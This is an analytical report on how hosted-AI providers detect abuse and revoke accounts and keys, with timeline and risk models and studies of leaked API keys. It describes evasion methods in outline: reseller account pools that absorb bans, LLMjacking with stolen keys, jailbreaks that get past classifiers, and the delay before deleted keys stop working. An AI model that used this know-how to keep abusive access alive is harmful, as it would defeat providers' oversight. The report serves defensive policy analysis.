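# Cutting Off Abusive Accounts and Keys: How Much Protection AI Providers Get from Fast Detection and Revocation

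## How access to a hosted model is granted and withdrawn

Most people who use a large AI model don't have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet, through an app or other software, to a model running in a data centre. A model offered this way is a hosted model, and the company that answers the requests is its provider. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse to answer. It can disable the credential sent with the request, end a login session, or ban the customer, each of which is a cut-off.

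Providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut off access to combat fraud, hacking and other misuse. How much harm this prevents is less clear. It depends on when the cut-off happens, who holds which credential, and which company can revoke it. A ban imposed after the abuser has finished prevents none of the harm, and a banned abuser may regain access another way.

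### Accounts, keys and tokens

An account is the provider's record of a customer, containing a login, contact details and usually a means of payment. Businesses have an organisation, which puts several people and their usage under one contract and one bill. People log in and type their requests, while software sends them through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Each API request includes an API key, a secret string that the provider looks up to find which organisation to charge.

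An API key carries no information about who is sending it. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares a key to a credit card number, because anyone who obtains it can run up charges on the owner's account. Engineers call such credentials bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without having to prove anything further. A thief who copies a key from a public code repository has the same access as the firm that pays for it. The firm still has its key, so it may notice nothing until the bill arrives.

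A session token is a temporary credential that keeps a person or program logged in. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. Some tokens are references whose status the server looks up at each request, so the next request fails once the provider cancels the record. Others are self-contained and carry their own permissions and expiry time under a digital signature. A server that checks only the signature cannot detect a later cancellation. API Evangelist (2026) explains that such a token keeps working until it expires, even if the provider has disabled the account. Lookups leave a smaller gap, because a cancellation may reach some servers before others. The revocation delay is the time a credential keeps working after someone has ordered it disabled.

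The usual remedy is to make tokens expire quickly. If a self-contained token lasts for a time *L* and the provider refuses to renew it after a ban, the token keeps working for at most *L* after the ban, and for *L*/2 on average if the ban falls at a random moment in the token's life. For a one-hour token, that average is half an hour. Ordinary API keys have no such limit. Okta, a company that sells login systems, points out that a leaked static key works until somebody disables it. Disabling one credential also leaves the same person's other credentials working, so *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a single command that revokes all of a user's tokens and forces a new login.

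### The routes to a model, and who can close them

A provider alone controls access to its own app and API. Anthropic (2026) lists warnings, suspension and termination among its penalties. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers direct access to its Gemini models, lists four escalating steps: an email to the customer, temporary limits on usage, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, closure of the account. A customer facing suspension or closure gets a link for appeals.

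Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access through their cloud platforms to models that other companies developed. The cloud company issues the customer's credentials, and often only it can withdraw them. On Amazon Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon's cloud arm AWS, model developers have no access to the AWS accounts in which their models run. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email a customer to ask about suspect use, and may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or fails to reply. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres, does not show OpenAI the prompts, and throttles and suspends customers itself.

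Which company processes the data varies by product. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the processor for Claude on Microsoft's platform and for one version of Claude on Google's cloud, and Google as the processor for another version. The companies' descriptions do not always match. Google Cloud tells customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 that they must share the retained prompts and responses with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that this data stays with Google. None of these pages describes a ban on one access route extending to another, so, based on these documents, a person whom Anthropic has banned might still have a working AWS account.

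When a product is built on the API, the provider's one customer may have thousands of users the provider doesn't know. A tutoring app, for example, may send its pupils' questions to a hosted model under the app maker's key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that makers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a scrambled string that is unique to one end user and does not reveal the user's name. Makers have a good reason to send identifiers, because they can limit who loses access. When suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold on certain models, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the whole organisation if it sends no identifiers, but only for the individual user if it does. Under a similar system for biology and chemistry, OpenAI can block an identifier from all further GPT-5 requests, but it relies on the app maker to stop the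 blocked person from signing up again, and the maker can lose its own access after repeated violations. Some authorised go-betweens also pass identifiers on, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its routing service sends them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Unauthorised resellers, or relays, also stand between customers and the provider. The customer pays the reseller and receives a key to the reseller's server, which forwards each request to the provider through one of the accounts in the reseller's stock, called an account pool. Okta describes one service that openly advertised this arrangement, with accounts bought for their free sign-up credits. The provider can cut off the accounts in the pool but cannot ban the customers, because only the reseller knows who they are.

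The last route is through an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Someone who runs a copy on their own hardware (a local model) needs no account or key, so there is nothing to revoke. If they rent the hardware, the company that owns it can still cut off their access.

### Blocking a request and cutting off an account

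Providers also stop individual requests, which is a separate defence from withdrawing access. Microsoft runs content filters while the model is producing its answer, and uses a separate system to look for recurring patterns that may lead to a suspension. OpenAI also handles complaints about a blocked response separately from checks on the whole account. The two defences support each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into harmful and harmless, which run before or after the answer goes out. Their results help investigators find the accounts to ban.

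Blocking a request can keep the answer from reaching the abuser, but the abuser can try again, and a block will miss a request that looks harmless on its own. Cutting off the account or key stops its further requests, but only after some have been answered. This report assesses the value of quickly detecting abuse and cutting off access, so blocks matter here mainly as an early sign that something is wrong with an account.

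### The response as a timeline

A cut-off consists of seven events. The clock times below are invented and assume that the abuse starts at 9 a.m.

| Event | Time | Interval since the event before |
|---|---|---|
| First abusive request | 09:00 | |
| First signal (an alert, a complaint, an odd bill) | 11:00 | Signal delay: 2 hours |
| Recognition that this is abuse | 15:00 | Triage time: 4 hours |
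| Decision to act | 15:30 | Decision time: 30 minutes |
| Order to disable | 15:40 | Ordering delay: 10 minutes |
| Last accepted request | 15:45 | Revocation delay: 5 minutes |
| Return with equivalent access | 18:45 | Return time: 3 hours |

Two sums of these intervals have names of their own. Detection latency runs from the first abusive request to recognition, six hours here. Time to cut-off runs from the first abusive request to the last accepted one:

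time to cut-off = detection latency + decision time + ordering delay + revocation delay

In the example, that comes to six hours and 45 minutes. Halving the revocation delay would save two and a half minutes, while halving the detection latency would save three hours. The intervals are kept separate because the relative savings would differ with other numbers.

The sum only works if the abuser continues until the cut-off. If the abuser gets what they want by noon and leaves, the last accepted request falls at noon, before anyone has recognised the abuse. The interval is then short because the abuser left, so it doesn't measure how fast the provider acted.

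Providers describe the stages but not how long they take, and Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud set no deadline for any of them. At Microsoft, classifiers score content, other software looks for patterns in how often and how severely a customer offends, and an automated or human reviewer confirms the finding. Microsoft then emails the customer. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends anything. This is fair to customers flagged by mistake, but it also gives real abusers more time. AWS and Google Cloud may also write to the customer.

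### Three cases that need different action

The simplest case is an account the abuser owns. Everything in it belongs to the abuser, so the provider can ban the whole account, including its keys and sessions. Disabling a single key would achieve little, because the abuser could create another. Anthropic, for example, lets customers generate a new key on the same page where they delete the old one. If the provider has judged correctly, the ban harms no innocent users, and the remaining concern is how soon the abuser returns.

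Running a paid model on someone else's stolen credentials is called LLMjacking. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes a version in which an intruder controls a customer's cloud identity and uses the models, or sells access to them, while the customer owes the charges. Stolen keys are harder to handle because banning the account would punish the victim, so the provider needs to revoke only the stolen credential and issue its owner a new one.

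Disabling a stolen key also hurts its owner, because the thief and the owner are using the same key. Every program that uses it stops working until somebody installs a new one. For a company whose product depends on the model, this is an outage that lasts until staff find every place where the key is stored. Anthropic advises customers to use separate keys for development, testing and live service, so that they can shut down one use and keep the rest running.

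A provider therefore has reason to hesitate before revoking a busy customer's key on thin evidence. Evidence of theft is often thin because the thief's requests carry a valid credential. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* calls such thefts difficult to detect unless someone can monitor the traffic for abnormal behaviour. Keys that leak in public are an exception, because GitHub, the code-hosting site, scans public repositories for Claude keys and reports them to Anthropic, which automatically deactivates them and emails the owner. Anthropic can then learn of a leak before anyone abuses the key, and it evidently considers this protection worth the outage for the customer.

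A reseller has many unrelated customers. Some want a lower price, others live where the provider does not sell, and a few may be doing serious harm. Their requests arrive mixed together under one account, and if the reseller spreads one customer's requests over a pool of accounts, no single account shows everything that customer is doing. Banning one account leaves the rest of the pool working, and the harmful customer may not even notice. Okta reports that some of the more sophisticated services connect to models from several providers, which reduces the disruption when one provider shuts accounts down. To be effective, a provider has to find the linked accounts, disable them together, and make new ones harder to open. If the pool includes stolen keys, the owner of each key also needs a replacement.

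These cases can look much alike when first detected, since each shows up as a valid credential with unusual traffic. The provider spends part of the decision time working out which case it is.

### What zero data retention hides

Some customers have zero data retention (ZDR) arrangements, under which the provider does not store their requests and responses after answering, so it has very little to review. Firms that handle health records or confidential financial data want this because their prompts contain other people's private information. Anthropic grants ZDR on request, one organisation at a time. If someone stole such an organisation's key, the provider presumably would not store the thief's requests and responses either.

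Under zero data retention (ZDR), automated checks still run on each request as it passes. Anthropic keeps the results of those checks to enforce its rules, and it may hold flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. The provider loses whatever no check flagged, so it cannot later compare those requests with others. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing ZDR-compatible checks evaluate each interaction individually. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Neither question might trigger a check, and without a record linking the two, the provider may never recognize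 the pattern.

Weaker arrangements have a similar effect. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of storage and human review, but warns that detection may then be less accurate. For most of its own models, Google Cloud by default does not log suspicious prompts from customers who have signed a master agreement.

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed how they handle records of customers' interactions in 2026. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, with exceptions for some eligible organisations. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which keeps the records in the customer's own storage, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer holds. Software compares interactions over time and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, which OpenAI can use to decide on enforcement.

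Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff handle them. This works well for a stolen key, since the owner learns of the theft and can plan the key's replacement. It would work less well if the customer were the abuser, and the announcement does not specify what signal Anthropic would receive in that case.

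## Models of how response speed reduces harm

The value of a fast response depends on how long the harmful task takes, how soon the abuser gets back in, and whether the work done so far survives the ban. For example, a cut-off after six hours can ruin a project that needs six weeks of access, but it comes too late to stop one that needs twenty minutes. Models can show how these factors combine, even where nobody has measured them well.

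### A ban counted as lost time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how an AI developer could include bans in a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk from a system stays below a stated threshold. The developer and numbers in their example are hypothetical.

The abuser is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer's defences include a model trained to refuse, classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, identity checks on new customers, and bans. A customer who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the customer to the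 authorities.

The developer measures how much these defences slow a novice by employing a red team, people whose job is to get past them. Each member works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number the model answers against the time spent evading the defences. Bans interfere with this measurement because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse), and the results become erratic.

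Clymer and colleagues split the test in two. In the main evaluation, nobody loses an account. When the system would have banned a red-teamer, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, which hurts their score and so still gives them a reason to avoid bans. A separate red team then runs a "ban evaluation" to find out how long the penalty should be, by trying to get past the identity checks after a ban. Experts adjust the figure for illegal routes that the testers can't try. The developer has to repeat the ban evaluation only if the identity checks change.

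The penalty is essentially the return time from the timeline above. Detection speed enters the model indirectly, through the number of bans a person collects on the way to a given number of answers. The paper writes E(r) for the total time lost to the defences, where r is the number of harmful requests answered so far. It gives no formula for E(r), but the procedure amounts to

E(r) = J(r) + n(r) × B

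where J(r) is the time spent on jailbreaks, n(r) is the number of bans along the way and B is the penalty for each ban. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and the provider bans each account after five, which makes about 20 bans. At three days each, they cost the novice two months. At ten minutes each, they cost a little over three hours. A provider that detects abuse twice as fast but leaves sign-up that easy has doubled a very small number.

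### From lost time to lower risk

The next step converts lost time into risk, using what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Uplift is the extra harm people can do because the assistant is available. The model compares three situations: no assistant (none), an assistant without safeguards (pre, for "pre-mitigation") and the same assistant with safeguards (post). The formulas here use Risk for risk and H for damage. Clymer and colleagues use R and D, but those letters stand for return time and time to cut-off later in this section.

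| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts in a year |
| H | Expected damage from each successful attempt |
| t | Time a novice has put into an attempt |
| f_T(t) | Probability density of T, the total time a novice puts in |
| p_none(t), p_pre(t), p_post(t) | Chance of success for an attempt lasting time t, in each of the three situations |
| r | Number of harmful requests carried out so far |
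| Q | Harmful requests a novice carries out per unit of time when there are no safeguards |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered |

Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time people will invest and the chance of success without AI. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities inform p_pre and Q, and the red team supplies E(r). One equation connects the red team's results to the chance of success:

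p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The term r/Q is the time a novice needs to make r requests without safeguards. With safeguards, the novice needs an additional E(r) to reach the same chance of success. For example, someone who makes two requests a day reaches 20 requests on day 10. If evasion adds 30 days, they have the same chance of success on day 40 as they would have had on day 10 without safeguards. On a graph of success against effort, the curve moves to the right. E(r) varies from person to person, so a developer would presumably solve the equation for each value and average the results.

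How much the shift helps depends on the novices' patience. In each situation the risk is the success curve weighted by how long people persist:

Risk = a × H × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

Delaying the useful point from day 10 to day 40 removes most of the risk if most novices give up within a month, but much less if they are willing to spend a year. The uplift is then Risk(post) − Risk(none).

The paper's formula for Risk(none) contains p_pre, which is almost certainly a misprint for p_none, the term its definitions require. Safeguards can only add time, so p_post is never higher than p_pre. Subtracting the risk of the unsafeguarded assistant would therefore make the uplift zero or negative for every safeguarded assistant, however dangerous. With p_none, the formula matches the paper's description of existing risk as the risk in a world where nobody has deployed the assistant.

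Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so the model counts a ban purely as a delay. Because it leaves out the possibility that a ban frightens someone into stopping, or that a report leads to a police investigation, it probably undervalues bans in this respect. It could also overvalue them, because a banned novice may switch to another AI model instead of trying to get a new account.

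### Three months against one month

Safeguards that work at launch can fail later, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. The developer in the safety case keeps its red team working after release and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. The month is the time allowed for repairing the whole service after its defences have failed, which is separate from the time it takes to ban an account.

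Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check the one-month response time. Novices start their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, which is an easy method that works on any question. The assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. Over many runs, the annual risk climbs and levels off at a higher value. With the example settings, the risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month response is fast enough.

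The delay exists because even with full help, a novice needs time to succeed. For those who had already started, the simulation finds the point on the unsafeguarded curve that matches their progress and continues from there. The printed pseudo-code appears to add this earlier progress twice. If the program behind the graph did the same, it overstated the risk, and the real margin under those settings would be longer than three months.

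Neither number applies to a real provider. The paper describes the one-month period as arbitrary and the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The paper is also unclear about when the month starts. In the main claim, the month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, which would leave about two months for noticing it, but a footnote counts the time taken to notice the risk as part of the month.

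That difference matters because a gap in the defences can last a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A gap for contractors is less serious than a jailbreak that anyone can use, but this one lasted eleven months, and the safety case assumes that safeguards stay on. Better searching should help the company notice some other failures sooner. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report them.

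The safety case does not cover harms that happen quickly. Clymer and colleagues write that a one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. They find this kind of argument hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm, and they leave the problem to future work. Their calculation excludes such cases because their definition of an attempt has a two-week minimum.

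Whether a harm is slow or quick depends on the provider as well as the task. A harm is slow if it requires access for much longer than the provider takes to revoke it, and quick if it is complete before then. A task that takes twenty hours is slow for a provider that revokes access within an hour, but quick for one that takes a week.

### Access as a share of time

The arithmetic in the rest of this section is this report's own, with invented inputs. Suppose an abuser gains access, uses it until the provider cuts it off, finds a way back and repeats the cycle. Let D be the time to cut-off and R the return time. Then

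share of time with access = D / (D + R)

| Time to cut-off (D) | Access if R is 3 days | Access if R is 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| 1 day | 25% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 1.4% | 50% |

If the times vary between cycles, their averages give the long-run share. The later section on incident reports gives some observed durations that can replace these.

Cutting the response time from three weeks to one day removes most of an abuser's access if returning takes three days, but less than 4 percentage points if returning takes an hour. Access depends only on the ratio of return time to cut-off time, so doubling the return time has the same effect as halving the cut-off time. If cut-off takes one day and returning takes three, either change lowers access from 25% to about 14%. A provider that finds it hard to detect abuse faster might do just as well by making new accounts harder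 to open.

Under the formula, every hour of access is equally harmful. That fits a thief running up charges on a stolen key, or someone producing spam all day, better than it fits a single task with one harmful result at the end.

### When the next account is already open

An operator with an account pool has replacements ready, so R is close to zero and access stays close to 100% however fast the bans come. Speed then only raises the operator's costs. If an account costs $10 and the operator always needs one working, the daily cost is $10 divided by the account's life in days:

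| Life of each account | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| 21 days | $0.48 |
| 1 day | $10 |
| 1 hour | $240 |

Cutting the response time from 21 days to one hour makes access about 500 times as expensive. Whether that stops someone depends on how much the access is worth to them. Someone looking for a cheap chatbot would give up long before the price reached $240 a day. The novice in the safety case has just under $30,000, which would pay for about four months of continuous access, or longer if they didn't need it around the clock.

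*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) identifies the same weakness in its own proposed defence, which looks for misuse across a user's whole history. The defence must tie that history to a stable identity, such as an account, and a determined adversary could use several. The paper notes that using several accounts has operating costs, and that opening and rotating them may create unusual patterns that the provider can detect across its platform.

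Detecting those patterns could reduce harm more than banning individual accounts faster. Suppose an operator has a pool of 20 accounts, each of which lasts a day once it is in use. If the provider bans them one at a time, the operator has 20 days of unbroken access. If the provider links the accounts and bans all 20 on the first day, the operator has one day of access and must build a new pool. The D/(D+R) formula then applies again, with R as the time needed to build that pool. If rebuilding takes three days, the operator has access 25% of the time.

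### Tasks that finish before detection

For a quick harm, the abuser's chance of finishing before being cut off matters, and return time doesn't, because the abuser has no need to return. A simple assumption is that the provider is equally likely to catch the abuser in any hour, however long the abuse has lasted. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution. If the average detection time is M and the cut-off is immediate, a task of length L finishes with probability e^(−L/M).

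If a provider takes an average of 24 hours to cut off access, a task that needs one hour of uninterrupted access finishes 96% of the time, a 24-hour task 37% of the time, and a week-long task about 0.1% of the time. The protection from a given response speed therefore depends heavily on how long the task takes.

Moderate improvements in detection speed hardly help with one-hour tasks. Halving the average detection time to 12 hours still lets 92% of them finish. The provider would need an average of about 87 minutes to stop half of them, and about 26 minutes to stop nine in ten. With an even shorter average, it would be close to judging each request as it arrives. Blocking individual requests is therefore a more promising defence against quick harms than banning accounts afterwards.

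The exponential assumption is convenient but could be badly wrong. If automated checks catch half of all abusers almost at once and human reviewers catch the rest after 48 hours, the average is again 24 hours, but only half of the one-hour tasks finish, compared with 96% under the exponential assumption. An average detection time is therefore a poor guide to protection against quick harms unless the provider also gives the spread.

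### Work that survives the ban

The 0.1% figure for a week-long task is too optimistic because it assumes that the abuser gets only one attempt and loses all progress when cut off. Most language model output is text or code, which abusers can save on their own computers. When they regain access, they can continue from where they stopped.

The difference is enormous for long tasks. Suppose a task needs L days of access, cut-offs arrive at random with an average of D days between them, and each return takes R days. If the abuser has to start again after every cut-off, the expected time to finish is (D + R) × (e^(L/D) − 1). If the work carries over, it is L × (1 + R/D). For a ten-day task with a three-day return time:

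| Average time to cut-off | Abuser starts again each time | Work carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 15 days | 11 days |
| 1 day | 241 years | 40 days |
| 1 hour | Practically never | 2 years |

When a provider cuts abusers off within a day on average, those who lose their work have almost no chance of finishing the task, and those who keep it are delayed by a month. Faster cut-offs still help in the right-hand column, because each one delays the abuser by another three days. An abuser with a pool of accounts avoids this delay and finishes the task in ten days at any response speed. If each account lasted an hour, the abuser would use about 240 accounts, which would cost $2,400 in total.

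The safety case also assumes that an abuser's work carries over from one account to the next. A ban adds to E(r), the time lost, but never reduces r, the number of requests already answered. This seems a reasonable default for text and code, though some things may not survive a ban, such as conversations stored only in the account or a jailbreak that the provider has since patched. The provider also learns from each case and may recognise the same person sooner next time, while the abuser may learn how they were detected. Either would change D from one account to the next, and the formulas above don't account for this.

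### What counts as "promptly enough"

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a speed requirement among its conditions for releasing a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under this condition, called "rapid remediation", the policy required Anthropic to show that it would identify and remedy any compromise of the system, such as a jailbreak, "promptly enough" to keep the system from meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm.

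The policy tied the deadline to the harm and gave no number of hours or days. As in the models above, a response is prompt enough if it comes before the abuser has gained much. A response within days might be prompt enough for a weapons project that takes months, but almost no ban would come soon enough for a harm that needs one short session. The policy's examples of remedies were rapid patching, reports to law enforcement and keeping the logs that these require. They did not include banning accounts, although a later passage provided for restricting access in emergencies.

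Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the phrase "promptly enough" does not appear in the current text, version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic still listed that version as current when it last updated the policy's web page on 2 December. The nearest equivalent is an industry-wide recommendation about models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Developers should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this will probably require restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or measures for quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations", with a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat them for long.

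"Acting on violations" covers bans more naturally than the old wording did, but the "and/or" lets a developer rely on restricting the model's behaviour and make no argument about response speed. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this recommendation but does not guarantee it. Its own plan at this level lists classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, but gives no response time for any of them. Anthropic explains that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, so it now prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make. Under either version, an outsider who learned that Anthropic takes a day to ban an abuser could not judge whether that is fast enough without also knowing how long the harm takes and how soon the abuser can return.

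## Experiments and tracking studies on leaked keys

The formulas above use invented times, but researchers have measured some real ones for keys that leak in public. They plant working keys and wait for strangers to use them, delete keys and time how long the keys keep working, and retest other people's leaked keys weeks or years later. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against leaked keys, so they gain from alarming results. Most of the studies also mix AI keys with credentials for databases, payments and cloud services, all of which security professionals call "secrets".

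### How soon strangers use a planted key

*LLMjacking in the Wild*, by Cabra, describes an experiment in which the security company Entro deliberately leaked AWS keys on GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and programmers' forums on Reddit. Such keys can give access to the AI models on Amazon Bedrock as well as other cloud services. The first attempt to use a key came 17 minutes after the leak on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. Intruders looked up which models the account could reach, then tried hundreds of times to run them. All of these attempts failed because Entro had set the keys' permissions to block them.

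Cabra, Entro's director of product marketing, does not give the number of keys, so it is hard to know how reliable the 17-minute average is. The average also combines three sites, and the site seems to matter a lot. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes a test with bait keys in three public repositories, one each on GitHub and its competitors GitLab and Bitbucket. The GitHub bait was used 43 times in an hour and the GitLab bait twice. Nobody used the Bitbucket bait for 48 hours.

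Three repositories is a tiny sample, and some of the 43 uses may have been harmless, since security companies also test the keys they find. The count may also be too low, because some scanners recognise this kind of bait and avoid it. Both tests indicate that the owner of a key leaked on GitHub has only minutes to act, and Truffle Security estimates about five.

In an older test, the intruders got the models to work. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that Permiso, another security company, leaked a single AWS key on GitHub and recorded every prompt and answer. Within minutes, someone was using the key to power a sex-chat service. The service made more than 75,000 successful model calls in two days, and those calls accounted for most of a $3,500 bill.

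AWS spotted the leak quickly and sent Permiso several alerts. It also automatically blocked the key from creating user accounts or starting new cloud resources, but the restrictions did not cover Bedrock at the time. AWS added Bedrock to them at about the time the story came out. In its reply to Krebs, AWS complained that the researchers had ignored its warnings and said it had later stopped the abuse by restricting the account further.

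The complaint is fair, so the two days are a poor estimate of how long an attentive customer would take. Still, AWS learned of the leak early, and most of the two days passed between the first alert and an action that covered the models. An owner who never reads the alerts would have done no better than Permiso.

### How long a deleted key goes on working

Leon (2026), working for the security company Aikido, measured the revocation delay in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The delay ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16.

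Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion. Service-account keys, which programs use to identify themselves to Google Cloud, took about 5 seconds, and keys in a newer format made for Gemini took about a minute.

The delay comes from the way Google spreads its work over many servers. If every server had to check each key against one central database, every request would have to wait for the result, and a fault in the database could stop the whole service. Servers therefore tend to rely on copies of the records, and a change reaches the copies one after another. Engineers call this eventual consistency, because the copies match in the end but can differ for a while. The differences usually go unnoticed, but the same request with a deleted key may fail at one server and succeed at another.

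Leon's results therefore varied widely. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In five further trials, Leon sent requests from three regions at once. Over the whole delay, about 49% of requests from the United States and Europe succeeded, compared with 22% from Southeast Asia. Leon could not determine why from outside Google.

The owner can't see any of this, because Google's console immediately removes the key from view and displays a message that it no longer works. If requests keep coming, the console groups the failed ones with requests made with any other deleted key. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and watching the account's usage during that time. The worst case may be longer than 23 minutes, since a thief who sends more requests than Leon did might keep finding servers that have not yet registered the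 deletion.

Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", saying the delay was a known property of the system. On 22 May 2026 it reopened the report and gave it P0 priority, which Enterprise DNA's *Google API keys active 23 minutes after deletion* (2026) describes as the company's highest internal severity level. Google had not announced a date for a fix at that point and does not seem to have announced a fix since.

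Owners have also been careless with the slow keys. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) explains that developers long regarded them as low-risk identifiers and built them into apps. Some of them now also give access to Gemini. The security firm Quokka found over 35,000 such keys in about 250,000 Android apps, and Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 on public websites that worked with Gemini.

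All of these times are for keys that the owner deleted. A provider may use a different mechanism when it bans an account, and keys from OpenAI or Anthropic could take more or less time to stop working than Google's.

### How long leaked keys survive

Revocation that takes effect within minutes helps only if someone requests it. *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, a study by Leon for Truffle Security, tracked 10,000 working secrets that had appeared in public GitHub repositories between 28 September and 17 October 2023. Leon tested each one daily for 31 days. At the end, 74% still worked, though "never" in the title overstates this result because the tracking lasted only a month. Most of the revocations came in the first three days, so an owner who has not acted by then will probably not act within the month.

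Other studies cover longer periods:

| Source | Secrets followed | Time of the last test | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | 10,000 on GitHub | 31 days after the leak | 74% |
| Truffle Security | Over 22,000 on GitLab and Bitbucket | Six months after a scan in autumn 2025 | 80.9% |
| GitGuardian | Valid secrets found in 2022 | January 2026 | 64% |

The last row comes from *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026). GitGuardian, like Truffle Security, sells software that looks for leaked secrets.

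More secrets survived six months on GitLab and Bitbucket than survived one month on GitHub, probably in part because the GitLab and Bitbucket secrets were older. Leon caught secrets as they leaked, when owners are most likely to react, whereas the GitLab and Bitbucket secrets had built up over 16 years, and many of their owners had already had years to act.

All of these samples start with secrets that worked when the researchers tested them, so a key that its issuer disabled within seconds would probably never be included. The rates therefore describe keys that automatic revocation missed, and are likely too pessimistic about leaked keys in general.

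Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports on a search of 224 million public repositories, copied in August 2025. In July 2026, the company tested the secrets it had found, and 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than 784 days. The count is a good measure of how many leaked keys are still usable, but it excludes revoked secrets, so it can't show what share of owners respond to a leak.

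*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a vendor's count of leaked secrets is not complete, because it depends on which types of secret the scanner recognises and how the vendor handles duplicates. The paper also cites supporting academic work, a 2019 study by Meli and colleagues that found many secrets on GitHub were still valid long after they were published.

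A much smaller number than these, a median of 94 days to fix a leak, often appears in discussions of leaked keys. It comes from the yearly data breach survey by Verizon, the American telecoms company. Verizon's *2025 DBIR Executive Summary* (2025) attributes the median to "our research", but the full *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) credits it to one of Verizon's data suppliers, and the chart beside it covers only 141 cases.

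Verizon's 141 cases are leaked secrets of any kind that somebody had discovered on GitHub. They presumably leave out the worst cases, because a leak that nobody ever fixes has no repair time. In the GitLab and Bitbucket sample, four in five secrets outlived six months, so the median there must be far longer than 94 days. The Verizon figure is best read as a rough guide to how long organisations take when they do eventually deal with a leak.

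### What owners do when somebody tells them

Owners may leave leaked keys working because they don't know about the leak, or because they know and don't act. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study by university researchers in the United States and the Netherlands, tested this by notifying owners. The researchers searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and found 1,748 that worked, including 181 for OpenAI. Archived copies of the pages showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average.

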